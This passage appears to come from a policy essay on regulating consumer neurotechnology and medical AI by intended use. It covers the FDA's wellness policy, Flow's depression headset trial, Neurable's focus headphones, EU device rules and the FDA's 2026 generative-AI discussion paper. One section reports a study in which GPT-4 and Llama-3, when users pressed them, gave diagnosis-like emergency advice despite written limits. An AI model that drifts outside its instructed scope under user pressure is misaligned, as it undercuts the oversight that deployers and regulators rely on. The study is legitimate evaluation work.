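The FDA could reverse its decision not to regulate this hardware by issuing new guidance, but Congress would have to change the law before the agency could regulate lifestyle software again. An app that trains attention is therefore less likely to lose its exemption than the headset that goes with it.

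The main addition in 2026 covers wearables that estimate measurements such as blood pressure without piercing the skin. They can now qualify if, among other conditions, their makers don't offer them as substitutes for an authorised device and their readings don't guide medical decisions. Readings that imitate clinical values must be validated. A "focus score" has no clinical equivalent, so this requirement doesn't seem to apply to it. The FDA also states that falling under the policy does not show that a product is safe or that it works.

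### Flow's headset for depression

The Swedish company Flow Neuroscience, by contrast, sought medical approval for the FL-100, a tDCS headset for home use. In December 2025 the FDA approved it for adults with moderate to severe depression that has not proved resistant to medication. *Home-based transcranial direct current stimulation treatment for major depressive disorder* (Woodham, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2024) reports the main trial, and the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2025) also describes its design and results.

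The researchers randomly assigned 174 adults in England, Wales and Texas to real or sham stimulation. Everyone wore the same headset at home for half an hour, five times a week for three weeks and then three times a week for seven more. The real current was 2 milliamps. The sham current rose to 1 milliamp, faded within seconds, and returned briefly at the end to produce the usual tingling. Participants could stay on an antidepressant if their dose was stable. The researchers measured depression on the Hamilton scale, which runs from 0 to 52, and both groups began at about 19.

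| After ten weeks | Real stimulation | Sham |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 9.4 points | 7.1 points |
| Score at least halved | 54.4% | 26.9% |
| Remission (score of 7 or less) | 44.9% | 21.8% |
| Skin redness | 63.5% | 18.5% |
| Trouble concentrating during stimulation | 14.1% | 3.7% |

Much of the improvement also occurred with the sham, which delivered no sustained current. Stimulation added an average of 2.3 points of improvement, and the FDA noted that researchers disagree about how large a difference patients would notice. But the extra improvement took many people past the thresholds for response and remission. For roughly every four people treated, one more had their score halved than with the sham. A general measure of quality of life showed no difference. Two people had mild burns after using dried-out pads.

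Of the participants on real stimulation, 78 per cent thought it was real, compared with 59 per cent of those on the sham. Participants on the sham who thought it was real improved by 8.6 points, while those on real stimulation who thought it was a sham, of whom there were only 17, improved by 7.2. Expecting to improve may have made people feel better, or feeling better may have led them to conclude that the current was on. When the FDA adjusted for the unequal guesses, the difference between real and sham stimulation among people who finished the trial fell only from 2.5 points to 2.1.

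A six-week Brazilian trial of the same headset in 210 people found no significant benefit over the sham, with or without an online therapy programme. The FDA considered this result and called the headset's benefit "modest", but judged that it outweighed the low risks.

Flow launched the headset in the United States in September 2026. Pennic's *Flow Neuroscience Launches FDA-Approved At-Home tDCS Treatment for Major Depressive Disorder* (2026) reports that patients need a prescription and that the app prevents overuse. It gives a remission rate of 57 per cent. The FDA's review lists three rates, each based on a different depression scale, and the highest matches this figure. In Europe, customers can buy the headset from Flow's website for 459 euros, according to Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approves First Home-Use Headset to Treat Depression in US* (2025).

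### Neurable's headphones

In October 2026, the American company Neurable began taking orders for the Neurable One, $499 wireless headphones with EEG electrodes in the ear cushions. Pero (2026), in *Neurable's Wireless Headphones Track How Close Your Brain Is to Burnout*, reports that they give feedback on focus and anxiety, and measure "capacity", which is how much longer the wearer can concentrate before burning out. IT之家's *Neurable One头戴式耳机发布* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, states that the headphones are not a medical device under American rules and can't be used to diagnose, treat or monitor any health condition.

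Neurable has published some evidence for its focus measure, mostly from its own research. *EEG-Based Focus Estimation Using Neurable’s Enten Headphones and Analytics Platform* (2021), a preprint about an earlier model, reports that the headphones performed as well as standard laboratory equipment on basic EEG tests. The researchers then gave people tasks that imitated concentration and distraction in an office. The formula that converts brain signals into a score is proprietary, so it is hard for outsiders to check. Neurable also describes a test with the US Air Force's research laboratory in which participants' scores fell when someone interrupted them, then recovered in 20 to 30 seconds. Participants gave correct answers faster when their scores were higher.

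Independent research makes the general idea plausible. *Assessing focus through ear-EEG* (Crétot-Richert, De Vos and colleagues, 2023) compared electrodes in and around the ear with a conventional EEG cap and found that both could distinguish easier mental tasks from harder ones. But the review *Smart Wearable EEG Devices* notes that ear and headphone devices cover only a small part of the head. Pero adds that hair can weaken the signal and that real-time readings may be less reliable than trends over weeks.

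Even an accurate focus score wouldn't show that the headphones help anyone focus. To test that, researchers could give some wearers their real scores and others made-up ones, and compare how much work they did. Neurable's published tests concern measurement, not whether wearers focus better. In *Neurable One review*, a November review for Engadget, Cooper (2026) credits the headphones with helping him stay focused, and they may have. But people often try harder when they know that something is monitoring them, and that would happen even if the score were wrong.

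The FL-100 had to pass a trial with a sham group before it could be sold for depression, while the Neurable One could be sold for focus without any trial. The difference in risk justifies some of this disparity, but it doesn't help buyers predict what the $499 headphones will do for them.

### Whether approval lends credibility to similar products

Benefits and Pensions Monitor's *Device wins strict FDA approval for at-home depression treatment* reports that Flow's chief executive, Erin Lee, chose the FDA's most demanding approval procedure over a less strict one to strengthen public confidence in the headset. Some of that confidence could spread to other headsets that look similar and use the same current. Flow is also linked to the enhancement market through its 2021 purchase of Halo Neuroscience, which sold stimulators to athletes.

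A healthy buyer can learn very little from the approval. In Flow's trial, researchers placed the electrodes to stimulate a region involved in mood, and they measured depression. They excluded people with epilepsy, bipolar disorder, brain implants, heart disease and many other conditions. A person who buys a stimulator online may have one of these conditions and not think to mention it, and often nobody will ask. Trouble concentrating was among the side effects more common with real than with sham stimulation, which weakens the case for selling the technique as an aid to focus.

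There is little direct evidence on whether consumers make this mistake about brain devices, but some consumers have made a similar one about decorative contact lenses. Zettler describes news reports of people injured by the lenses who had believed that the FDA had evaluated the products, although many had bought lenses that were sold illegally. Approval could also help consumers by giving people with depression a tested alternative to an unapproved stimulator.

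### What stimulation does for healthy people, and who buys it

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments with tDCS in healthy volunteers, and they disagree about what the results show. *Quantitative Review Finds No Evidence of Cognitive Effects in Healthy Populations* (Horvath, Forte and Carter, 2015) pooled studies of single sessions wherever at least two research groups had measured the same outcome. None of its 59 analyses, which covered memory, language and other abilities, found a significant effect. Critics objected that many of these analyses combined only a few small studies and so could have missed a real but modest effect.

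Mancuso and colleagues (2016) reviewed studies of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Their clearest finding was a small benefit when people received stimulation alongside memory training. Medina and Cason (2017) examined the pattern of published results. If an effect is real, most significant results should have p-values well below the usual cut-off, not just under it. They did not find this pattern in their samples of tDCS studies on cognition, which suggests that journals had mainly published results that were significant by chance.

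Consumer headsets may do worse than laboratory equipment. Steenbergen and colleagues (2016) tested a commercial tDCS headset made for video gamers and found that volunteers performed less accurately on a working-memory task with real stimulation than with sham stimulation.

For *Who Uses Direct-to-Consumer Brain Stimulation Products, and Why?* (2018), Anna Wexler, who studies the ethics of consumer neurotechnology, surveyed 339 people who had bought tDCS devices. They tended to be well educated, fairly wealthy and quick to try new technology. Many wanted to think better, but a substantial group was treating an illness, most often depression, and these users tended to report more success. A large minority had stopped using their device. Respondents volunteered and judged their own progress, so the survey can't show whether the devices worked. Depression also often improves with a placebo,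 as it did in Flow's sham group.

Wexler found that people who are ill also use brain stimulators sold as wellness products for enhancement. Botulinum toxin spread in the other direction, from patients to healthy people. A buyer with severe depression may put off seeing a doctor while using a stimulator.

### Evidence of intent beyond the seller's claims

A company can't always escape regulation by avoiding medical claims. The FDA's regulation on the intended use of devices, revised in 2021, lets the agency consider a product's design and the circumstances of its sale, as well as the maker's statements, as evidence of intent. But a maker's knowledge that doctors use an FDA-authorised device off-label is not enough by itself to prove a new intended use.

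In *United States v. Travia* (2001), a federal case that Zettler cites, the defendants were accused of selling balloons of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, at a rock concert. They had not labelled the balloons or advertised any effect on the body. The court held that the gas could still count as a drug, because people at the concert knew what the balloons were for and "the environment provided the necessary information between buyer and seller".

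The FDA relied on design as evidence in July 2025, when it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, which sells fitness wristbands. WHOOP had added a feature that estimates blood pressure and described it as a wellness tool. The FDA replied that measuring blood pressure is inherently connected with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever disclaimer the company attaches. Six months later, the new guidance listed a wristband that reports blood pressure as an example of an acceptable wellness product, provided the maker has validated the readings and doesn't imply a medical use. The strength of design as evidence therefore depends on the agency's current view of what a function is for.

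Past statements are harder for regulators to use. Engadget's *Neurable's brainwave-tracking Master & Dynamic headphones* reports that Neurable plans to detect Alzheimer's disease or ADHD before people know they have it, while its first product would promote what its chief executive called "good wellness hygiene". A regulator could cite that ambition if the headphones began to produce a reading that looked like a test for ADHD. On its own, the ambition only shows what the company hopes to sell one day, and treating every such hope as a medical claim would discourage companies from discussing their research.

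This kind of evidence matters more for recorders than for stimulators. A stimulator sold for memory already counts as a device because its maker intends it to affect the body. But an EEG headset that only records usually counts as a device only if its maker intends it for diagnosis or another medical purpose, so the regulator has to show what the recording is for.

### The European rule

The European Union's 2017 regulation on medical devices also applies to some products without a medical purpose. An annex lists these products, which include decorative contact lenses, dermal fillers, liposuction equipment, and equipment that sends electrical currents or magnetic fields through the skull to change brain activity. A company that sells a brain stimulator in Europe for gaming or relaxation therefore cannot avoid the rules by making no medical claim.

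In December 2022 the European Commission placed these non-medical stimulators in class III, the highest risk class. An independent body must assess the product before sale, and the maker needs clinical evidence. Because the product treats no disease, the maker must show that it performs as intended rather than that it has a medical benefit. The Commission also requires makers to consider risks such as wrongly placed electrodes and the long-term effects of repeated use. Transitional rules allow some older products to stay on sale for several more years.

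EEG headsets with no medical purpose are not in the annex. They fall under general laws on product safety and data protection, so Europe and the United States treat the Neurable One in much the same way. The practical difference concerns stimulators. An American regulator must decide to act against one sold as a wellness product, while European law explicitly requires an assessment.

Researchers who use brain stimulation, including Baeken and colleagues (2023), objected that class III greatly overstates the danger and could hold back research and treatment. Medical stimulators for depression have generally been in a lower class, so the same hardware can face stricter review when a company sells it to healthy people. The current is no more dangerous to them than to patients, but one can defend the stricter review because healthy people have less to gain.

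### How strict the rules should be

Supporters of light regulation can point to thousands of laboratory sessions without serious injury. Full approval is also expensive. The application fee alone is more than $500,000 for a large company, and few makers of relaxation headsets could afford a trial like Flow's. If the law took commercial stimulators off the market, some buyers would build their own, without the automatic current limits that a decent product has. EEG headsets may also help science. CFG's *promise and peril* argues that consumer devices can record brain activity continuously in ordinary life, though their signals are worse than those of medical equipment.

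Even where devices are lightly regulated, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the US law on deceptive advertising, can require sellers to have evidence for any health-related claim. In 2016 the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, agreed to pay $2 million to settle FTC charges that it had promised better performance at work and school without adequate proof. But this remedy comes after people have bought the product, and the market is so large that the FTC has to choose which cases to pursue.

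The case for stricter rules starts from the weak evidence of benefit, since even a small risk is hard to justify if a stimulator probably does little for a healthy person. Bad products can also stay on the market because buyers can't easily tell whether a headset has improved their memory. Sellers who operate as if the wellness policy covered them don't report injuries to the FDA, and the lack of reports may look like evidence of safety. EEG headsets also raise privacy concerns, which the FDA's low-risk condition doesn't cover because it is about physical safety. Neurable processes users' data on its own servers and keeps it for up to 18 months unless they ask for its deletion, according to IT之家. In 2024, Colorado and California addressed part of this problem by adding brain data to the sensitive information that their privacy laws protect.

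*The Regulation of Cognitive Enhancement Devices* (Maslen and colleagues, 2014) proposes a compromise in which regulators would assess the risks of every such device and keep dangerous ones off the market, but let adults decide whether a low-risk device is worth buying, as long as they have accurate information. This suits stimulators better than either the American policy, which the FDA seldom enforces against them, or Europe's decision to put them in its highest risk class. The proposal's weakness is that buyers are unlikely to get good information about benefits, because a company that doesn't have to prove a benefit has little reason to pay for a trial that might find none.

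Wexler and Reiner (2019) suggest that an independent group of experts could fill part of that gap by reviewing the main consumer products and publishing what is known about each. This would cost much less than approval and could cover apps and EEG headsets as well as stimulators. But it would depend on buyers looking up the reviews, and a company could keep selling a product after a bad review.

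## Medical AI authorised for one task and able to do many

Makers of hospital AI can't avoid the FDA as easily as headset makers can, because software that looks for disease in a scan has an obvious medical purpose. The agency has authorised more than 1,000 AI devices, according to MedTech Dive. Few of them are generative, producing new text or images. Most do one job, such as finding one kind of abnormality in one kind of scan, so authorisation for a single purpose suits them fairly well. It suits a language model much less well, because the same model can write up a consultation, explain a blood test or suggest a diagnosis, depending on what someone types.

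### Software that looks for one finding

The FDA typically does not regulate AI for scheduling, billing and other administrative work, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). For AI with a medical purpose, the maker writes an intended-use statement, and a carefully written statement is narrow.

ContaCT, a program from Viz.ai that the FDA authorised in 2018, has such a statement. The program analyses emergency CT scans of the brain's arteries for signs that a clot has blocked a large one, and alerts a stroke specialist if it finds them. Under the statement, the alert is a notification, not a diagnosis, and doctors still read every scan in the usual way. The statement specifies the type of scan, the finding, who receives the alert and what that person may conclude from it.

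A hospital can depart from any of these, for example by running the software on a different type of scan or by treating the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient has no clot. The second happens more easily because nobody has to decide to do it. In April 2022 the FDA wrote to health care providers about this class of stroke software because some of them might not know its intended use. The agency reminded them that the software doesn't replace a doctor's reading of the scan, and that some products don't check all the arteries in which a clot can lodge.

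An invented example shows why the difference matters. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 scanned patients have a blocked artery, and the software catches 90 per cent of the blockages and raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the other patients:

- alert: 90 patients with a blockage and 90 without
- no alert: 10 patients with a blockage and 810 without

If doctors read all 1,000 scans, 90 patients with a blockage get help sooner, and the other 10 wait about as long as they would have without the software. If doctors put off reading the 820 scans without an alert, those 10 may miss the few hours in which treatment works. The software is equally accurate in both cases, but the FDA reviewed only the first use.

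### Proposals for off-label AI

Doctors can legally use AI devices for unapproved purposes, just as they can other devices. *Regulating the Off-Label Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* (Davis, 2024) argues that this freedom is riskier with AI because doctors aren't trained to judge AI. A model trained mostly on data from one population may work worse for everyone else, and it's hard to trace how a complex model reached its answer. A dermatologist in the 1990s could reason that a toxin that relaxes eyelid muscles would also relax a forehead, but a radiologist has no comparable way to predict whether a model trained on adults will work on a child.

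Davis found that the FDA had failed to consider off-label use of AI devices at all, and had mostly issued non-binding guidance on AI. Davis proposes binding rules through formal rulemaking, cooperation between the FDA and the Federal Trade Commission, and further regulation by states and private bodies. States already license doctors, so their medical boards could set standards for using AI outside its authorised purpose. The proposal's weakness is that the 1997 law stops the FDA from interfering with how practitioners use a legally marketed device. A federal rule aimed at doctors would probably conflict with that law, leaving the FDA to regulate manufacturers.

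Courts have already put some of the responsibility on manufacturers. Davis discusses *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*, a 2017 case about the da Vinci surgical robot. The manual warned against using the robot for prostate removal in obese patients, but a surgeon used it for this operation on an obese patient, who had serious complications and died four years later. Washington State's Supreme Court held that the manufacturer had a duty to warn the hospital as well as the surgeon.

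Software makers can block some off-label uses as well as warn against them, whereas no drug company can make a tablet that works only in patients with narcolepsy. Image files usually record the patient's age and the part of the body scanned, so a program can be designed not to analyse a child's scan or the wrong organ. For software with one task, such a block could prevent much off-label use, though it couldn't stop a doctor from inferring too much from the absence of an alert.

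### What changes with language models

Blocking is harder when users can enter anything. According to MedTech Dive, generative devices may accept open-ended input, perform several tasks and give variable answers, which makes the limits of their intended use harder to know. A patient using a diet assistant can ask about chest pain in the next message and have no reason to notice that the question falls outside the device's intended purpose.

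The software can also perform tasks outside its authorised purpose without anyone asking it to. In a 2024 FDA example, summarised by the Norwegian Directorate of Health, a tool meant only to summarise a consultation might produce a diagnosis that nobody had discussed. The FDA told manufacturers to consider whether generative AI suited a product's intended use and whether adding it would raise the product's risk class.

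Updates after sale cause a separate problem. A manufacturer can describe future changes to a device in a "predetermined change control plan", submitted with its application, and then make them without applying again. This works if the manufacturer controls the changes, but many generative devices run on a foundation model that another company owns and may alter for its own reasons.

The third difficulty is testing. Regulators have traditionally had software tested on a representative sample of inputs. Eglovitch (2026), in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, reports the FDA's concession that this may not work for generative devices, because users can ask too many different things and get too many different answers.

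### Two chatbots told to stay within the rules

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions alone could keep a general model from acting as a medical device. The researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3, neither of which the FDA had authorised for clinical advice. They gave each model the FDA's criteria for decision-support software that doesn't count as a device, and in some runs its examples too. They then presented cases from several branches of medicine, first asking for preventive advice and later describing an emergency, such as an opioid overdose or a severe allergic reaction.

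Both models kept to the criteria when the question was about prevention. In emergencies they often recommended a specific diagnosis or treatment, which is what an authorised device would do:

| Share of emergency answers that were device-like | GPT-4 | Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Given the criteria | 100% | 52% |
| Given the criteria and examples | 100% | 80% |

Adding examples didn't help, and Llama-3 strayed more often with them. When the researchers instead had the user press for direct help, the rates ranged from 36 to 80 per cent.

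The researchers judged all the answers clinically appropriate. Some described things a bystander should do, such as giving naloxone for an overdose, while others, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, were suitable only for a trained clinician. If a model had followed its instructions and refused to mention naloxone, someone might have died. The experiment is evidence that written instructions don't reliably confine a model to its purpose, but it doesn't show that patients would have been safer if the instructions had worked. Both models are also several generations old, and newer ones may follow such instructions more reliably.

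### A note-taker and a health coach

On 5 February 2026 the UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), held a workshop with companies, clinicians, researchers and patient representatives on two commercial products that could expand beyond their stated purpose. The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* reports the participants' views and states that it is not an MHRA policy position.

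TORTUS transcribes a consultation and turns the medically relevant parts into notes and letters. Its maker has registered it, by self-declaration, as a Class I device, the UK's lowest risk class. The delegates asked when such a tool stops documenting a diagnosis and starts helping to make one. TORTUS is documenting if it only records that the doctor suspects pneumonia, but if it added that the symptoms also fit a blood clot in the lung, it would be supporting a clinical decision. Its maker would then probably need a higher classification and more evidence.

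The delegates didn't find an exact point at which this happens. They noted that connecting TORTUS more deeply to patients' electronic records could make errors more serious. They also described a "reliance bias paradox" in which, as the notes prove accurate, doctors may stop making the checks that are supposed to catch the remaining errors.

The other product, Nu, is an AI health coach from the digital health company Numan, which presents it as a wellness tool, not a medical device. Numan planned to have Nu explain customers' blood test results. Delegates thought Nu would approach the legal boundary once it interpreted an individual's medical data, or claimed to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. They found the boundary hard to place because current rules don't settle whether telling users they have low iron is a diagnosis, as telling them they are anaemic would be. Several delegates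 also thought that advice to walk 10,000 steps a day, which is ordinarily lifestyle advice, could count as medical advice for someone taking an obesity drug.

Wording is an unreliable guide to whether a product is a medical device. Delegates regarded "You have this disease" as a sign of a device but "You may have this disease" as less so, because it leaves the decision to the user. A company could exploit that distinction by adding one word. The distinction is also hard to reconcile with existing British guidance, under which even an indicative diagnosis may count as direct diagnosis when the user is a layperson. The delegates concluded more firmly that a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice" was not enough, and that a product's actual function and risks should decide whether it is a device.

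Delegates therefore wanted manufacturers to build limits into the product. A company could restrict answers to a set list of uses, switch off diagnostic output in a non-clinical tool, or send users to a professional when they describe something dangerous. Delegates also suggested that companies whose products fall just outside the rules publish a "Disqualification Statement", explaining why the product isn't a medical device and how they stop it from becoming one. The MHRA couldn't enforce such a statement, because it has no power over products that aren't devices.

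The delegates recognised that strict limits have a drawback. A customer whose regulated health coach won't discuss a blood test can paste the results into a general chatbot, which may answer without that restriction. The regulated product would look safer in its maker's records while its users took their riskiest questions elsewhere. The delegates responded by recommending that unregulated language models stop giving medical advice, but it is hard to see who would enforce this, and it would take away answers that many people find useful. A better way to test a limit would be to look at what users do after a refusal, which a manufacturer could partly learn by asking them.

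### Decision support and general chatbots

American law draws the line differently for software that advises professionals. In 2016 Congress removed some of it from the definition of a device, provided that it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
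3. It supports a health professional's decision.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The fourth condition is the hardest for a language model to meet. A model can write out reasons for its advice, but they may not reflect how it arrived at that advice. Urgent decisions are also a problem, because a doctor treating a heart attack has no time to check the reasoning.

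The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026, the day it reissued its wellness policy. Under the 2022 version, software that gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency no longer intends to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. This is sensible where there is one right answer, since adding worse options to a list doesn't help a doctor. But the software's maker has to judge in advance when only one option is appropriate, and if the tool takes open-ended questions, it has to do so for cases nobody has listed.

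The exemption doesn't cover software that advises patients, but general chatbots mostly stay outside device law anyway because their makers don't offer them for diagnosis or treatment. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, indicated in January 2026 that the agency would not pursue services like ChatGPT or Google that simply provide information. That month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which can draw on users' medical records, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

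Many people use chatbots for health questions anyway. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that these questions made up more than 5 per cent of all messages. If each person asked one question and one answer in 1,000 was dangerously wrong, 40,000 people a day would receive a dangerous answer. The true error rate is unknown and depends on the question. The benefit is just as hard to measure. Some of those people had no doctor to ask, and others went to hospital in time because of the answer.

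Makers of these systems know about the medical use, but under an intended-use test that knowledge alone counts for little. According to Medical Economics, the American Medical Association (AMA) has asked Congress to change that for mental health. It wants a law to stop chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental illness, and wants the FDA to review any tool that does either. The AMA argues that a chatbot can move from casual conversation to something like therapy within one session, and that a disclaimer shouldn't be enough to avoid review. It also wants to require systems that detect users at risk of suicide and direct them to help.

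### Which generative devices the FDA has authorised

When the FDA's advisers met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI for mental health, the agency had not authorised any such device. A month later it cleared UpDoc, which uses a language model to talk with patients under a clinician's supervision. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, the language model handles the conversation, while a fixed protocol, written as ordinary rules that the FDA can check line by line, determines the medical content.

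This design is one way to handle a model that can do many things, because most of the model's abilities never affect a medical decision. It also gives up much of what makes the model useful. UpDoc got its clearance by resembling a device already on sale, and it would be hard to find a similar device for a system that reasoned freely about any complaint.

Other companies sell generative features without applying for authorisation. In 2024 the glucose-sensor maker Dexcom added a feature to its over-the-counter sensors that uses generative AI to analyse users' data and give personalised wellness recommendations. Dexcom said it did not need a premarket submission, MedTech Dive reports.

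### The FDA's August 2026 paper

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft guidance nor a policy proposal, and it doesn't address whether the agency has the legal power to do what it discusses. Innolitics quotes the principle behind it, that the FDA "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices".

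**Two measures of risk.** The paper would place each function of a device on a grid. One axis is how much the function does on its own. At the lowest level it only gives information, such as a heart disease risk score, without telling anyone what to do. At higher levels it directs the user, then acts under a clinician's supervision, and finally acts alone. The other axis is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

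A function can be risky on one axis and not on the other. Advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high even though it is only information. A system that independently prescribed antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank lower than one that independently started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would judge how directive an output is by its substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the rating. It would also consider how a conversation is likely to develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end in instructions. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that functions for patients may need stricter control because patients are less able to recognise an error.

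The first axis matters because a supervisor can catch mistakes. Suppose a system acting alone is wrong in 2 per cent of cases, exposing 20 patients in 1,000 to an error. If a clinician reviews every output and catches 80 per cent of the errors, only 4 patients are exposed. But if the clinician comes to trust the system and catches just 20 per cent, the number rises to 16, and supervision has lost most of its value. A grid that rates products by their design would give both cases the same rating. The British delegates' worry about reliance therefore also applies to the American proposal.

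**Testing competence.** Nobody can test a medical AI on every input, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors are trained and licensed, which doesn't test them on every case they might meet either. Innolitics lists several recent medical papers the agency cites for the idea, including a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in JAMA. The agency would assess the finished product as users will encounter it, rather than the foundation model alone.

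The first stage is a large set of tests without patients. They would cover ten elements, grouped under safety, clinical skill, reliability across people and settings, and the ability to plan and use other software. One safety element is whether the device stays within its scope during long conversations or when a user tries to manipulate it. A device would also fail if it refused too much, which addresses the naloxone problem. It could also fail by sending everyone to the emergency department or by reassuring people who are seriously ill.

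The second stage would confirm the results in more realistic conditions. The FDA lists five methods, from the least demanding to the most:

1. Run the device on past patients' data.
2. Run it alongside current care, with its outputs hidden from the people providing that care.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Have clinicians judge its answers in real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, sometimes a randomised trial.

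Some devices would not need the last step. For questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with a typical clinician in practice. That choice could decide the outcome of many applications, because a device might match the typical clinician but fall well short of the panel.

A device maker that builds on another company's foundation model may not know how that company trained it. The paper suggests a voluntary, confidential "master file" in which the developer would describe the model's design, training data, known failures in health care and policy on announcing updates. Device makers could refer to the file with the developer's permission. The file wouldn't authorise the model for any use, and each device maker would still have to prove its own product. The FDA acknowledges that developers have limited incentive to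 disclose this information. The incentive could grow if device makers began to favour models with a file.

### Doctors, industry and lawyers respond

The comments the agency had received by the 19 October deadline were divided. RAPS's *GenAI* puts their number at more than 500.

Doctors' groups concentrated on responsibility. In Vaidya (2026), *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, they argue that technology companies should answer for the safety and performance of these devices because the companies are best placed to evaluate them. The AMA also called for oversight based on risk. The case for holding companies responsible is convincing for faults inside the model, which a doctor can't inspect, but less so when a hospital uses a note-taking tool to suggest diagnoses, against the maker's instructions, or gives doctors too little time to check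 the notes.

Business groups mainly want predictable rules. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but asks for clear criteria and worked examples, since two reviewers could place the same device differently. It warns that sharp boundaries on the grid would encourage companies to design products around those boundaries rather than the actual risk. It also opposes treating every function for patients as high risk. A tool that collects questions for the next appointment is much safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose today.

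The Chamber's more basic objection is to any claim of general "competency". It wants the FDA to test defined tasks under the intended conditions of use instead. This is reasonable, since language models are less consistent than doctors. A licensing exam works for doctors partly because a person who can answer hard questions about the heart rarely fails at easy ones. A language model's strengths are more uneven, so a high score on one set of questions is weaker evidence about the rest. But a regulator that tests only the intended tasks learns little about the unintended ones, which are bound to come up with open-ended input. The element on staying within scope partly addresses this problem, so the FDA would do well to keep it even if it adopts the Chamber's approach for everything else.

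Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't explain which generative functions are devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The law firm thinks formal guidance could take years. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years after that. Until then, companies would learn the rules from individual decisions, such as the one on UpDoc.

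In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) regards the proposed tests as familiar device testing under new names. Lenz thinks the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a manufacturer should specify what a device must do when its outputs vary. Without that specification, the tests have no standard to apply. Lenz also thinks the testing before sale fits the FDA's existing processes, while some of the controls after sale may need new powers.

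Some of these disagreements predate the paper. In January 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reported that the device industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update its procedures for authorising devices.

### Less evidence before sale and more after

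The paper's most important question is whether the FDA should accept more uncertainty when authorising a generative device in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers could repeat the original tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance.

Innolitics strongly supports the exchange, which would also save its clients money. It argues that a study before sale examines one version of a model on one group of people, and may be out of date by the time the product is sold. Monitoring can catch failures that no earlier study would have predicted, including those caused by a change to the foundation model. Lenz is more sceptical, noting that the FDA has allowed for such exchanges in its guidance on other devices but has been reluctant to make them.

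Monitoring also finds a failure only after it has reached someone. That may be acceptable for a tool that explains low iron, where a wrong answer can usually be corrected, but it is much harder to accept for a system that starts stroke treatment by itself. The FDA could use the two axes to allow more uncertainty where consequences are limited and require a prospective study where they are severe.

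The agency is already trying something similar. In December 2025 it announced a pilot called TEMPO, for digital devices that help people manage chronic conditions, including heart and metabolic disease, musculoskeletal problems and mental illness. It planned to choose up to ten manufacturers in each of four clinical areas. Those selected can ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, including authorisation before sale, while they collect and report data from real patients. The pilot is linked to a Medicare programme that pays for results, so participants have a reason to measure them. It covers devices with or without AI, and would let a company use a generative device with patients before the FDA had authorised it.

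Hospitals need to monitor these systems as well, and many run one language model for several jobs. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that they monitor shared capabilities, such as summarising or translating, instead of checking each job separately. The main advantage is that errors show up sooner. Suppose that a model leaves out something important in one summary in 200, and staff review 100 summaries a month for each job:

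- one job, 100 summaries: a 39 per cent chance of seeing at least one such error (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰)
- ten jobs together, 1,000 summaries: a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰)

Pooling works if the fault is common to all ten jobs. A model might summarise discharge letters well but omit allergies from surgical notes, and a good average would hide this. The MHRA's delegates said that a mistake about an allergy matters more than most other mistakes in a summary. A hospital would therefore still need separate checks for the few jobs in which an error could kill someone, and it can set those up only if it knows which jobs staff have given the model.

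## General-purpose AI under laws written around intended purpose

Employers, schools and banks, like hospital staff, use one language model for many tasks. In the European Union, a single law, the AI Act of 2024, covers them all. Its rules for AI systems depend on intended purpose, as do EU rules for medical devices. Legislators added separate rules for models that have no particular purpose.

### How the AI Act uses intended purpose

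*Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines intended purpose as the use "intended by the provider", as the provider describes it in its instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation. A provider is a company that supplies an AI system under its own name, and a deployer is an organisation that uses one in its work. The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

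A system's intended purpose determines whether it counts as high-risk, the most strictly regulated category of AI that the Act allows. Foreseeable misuse matters mainly after that classification, because only providers of high-risk systems must assess and reduce the risks of misuse as well as those of proper use.

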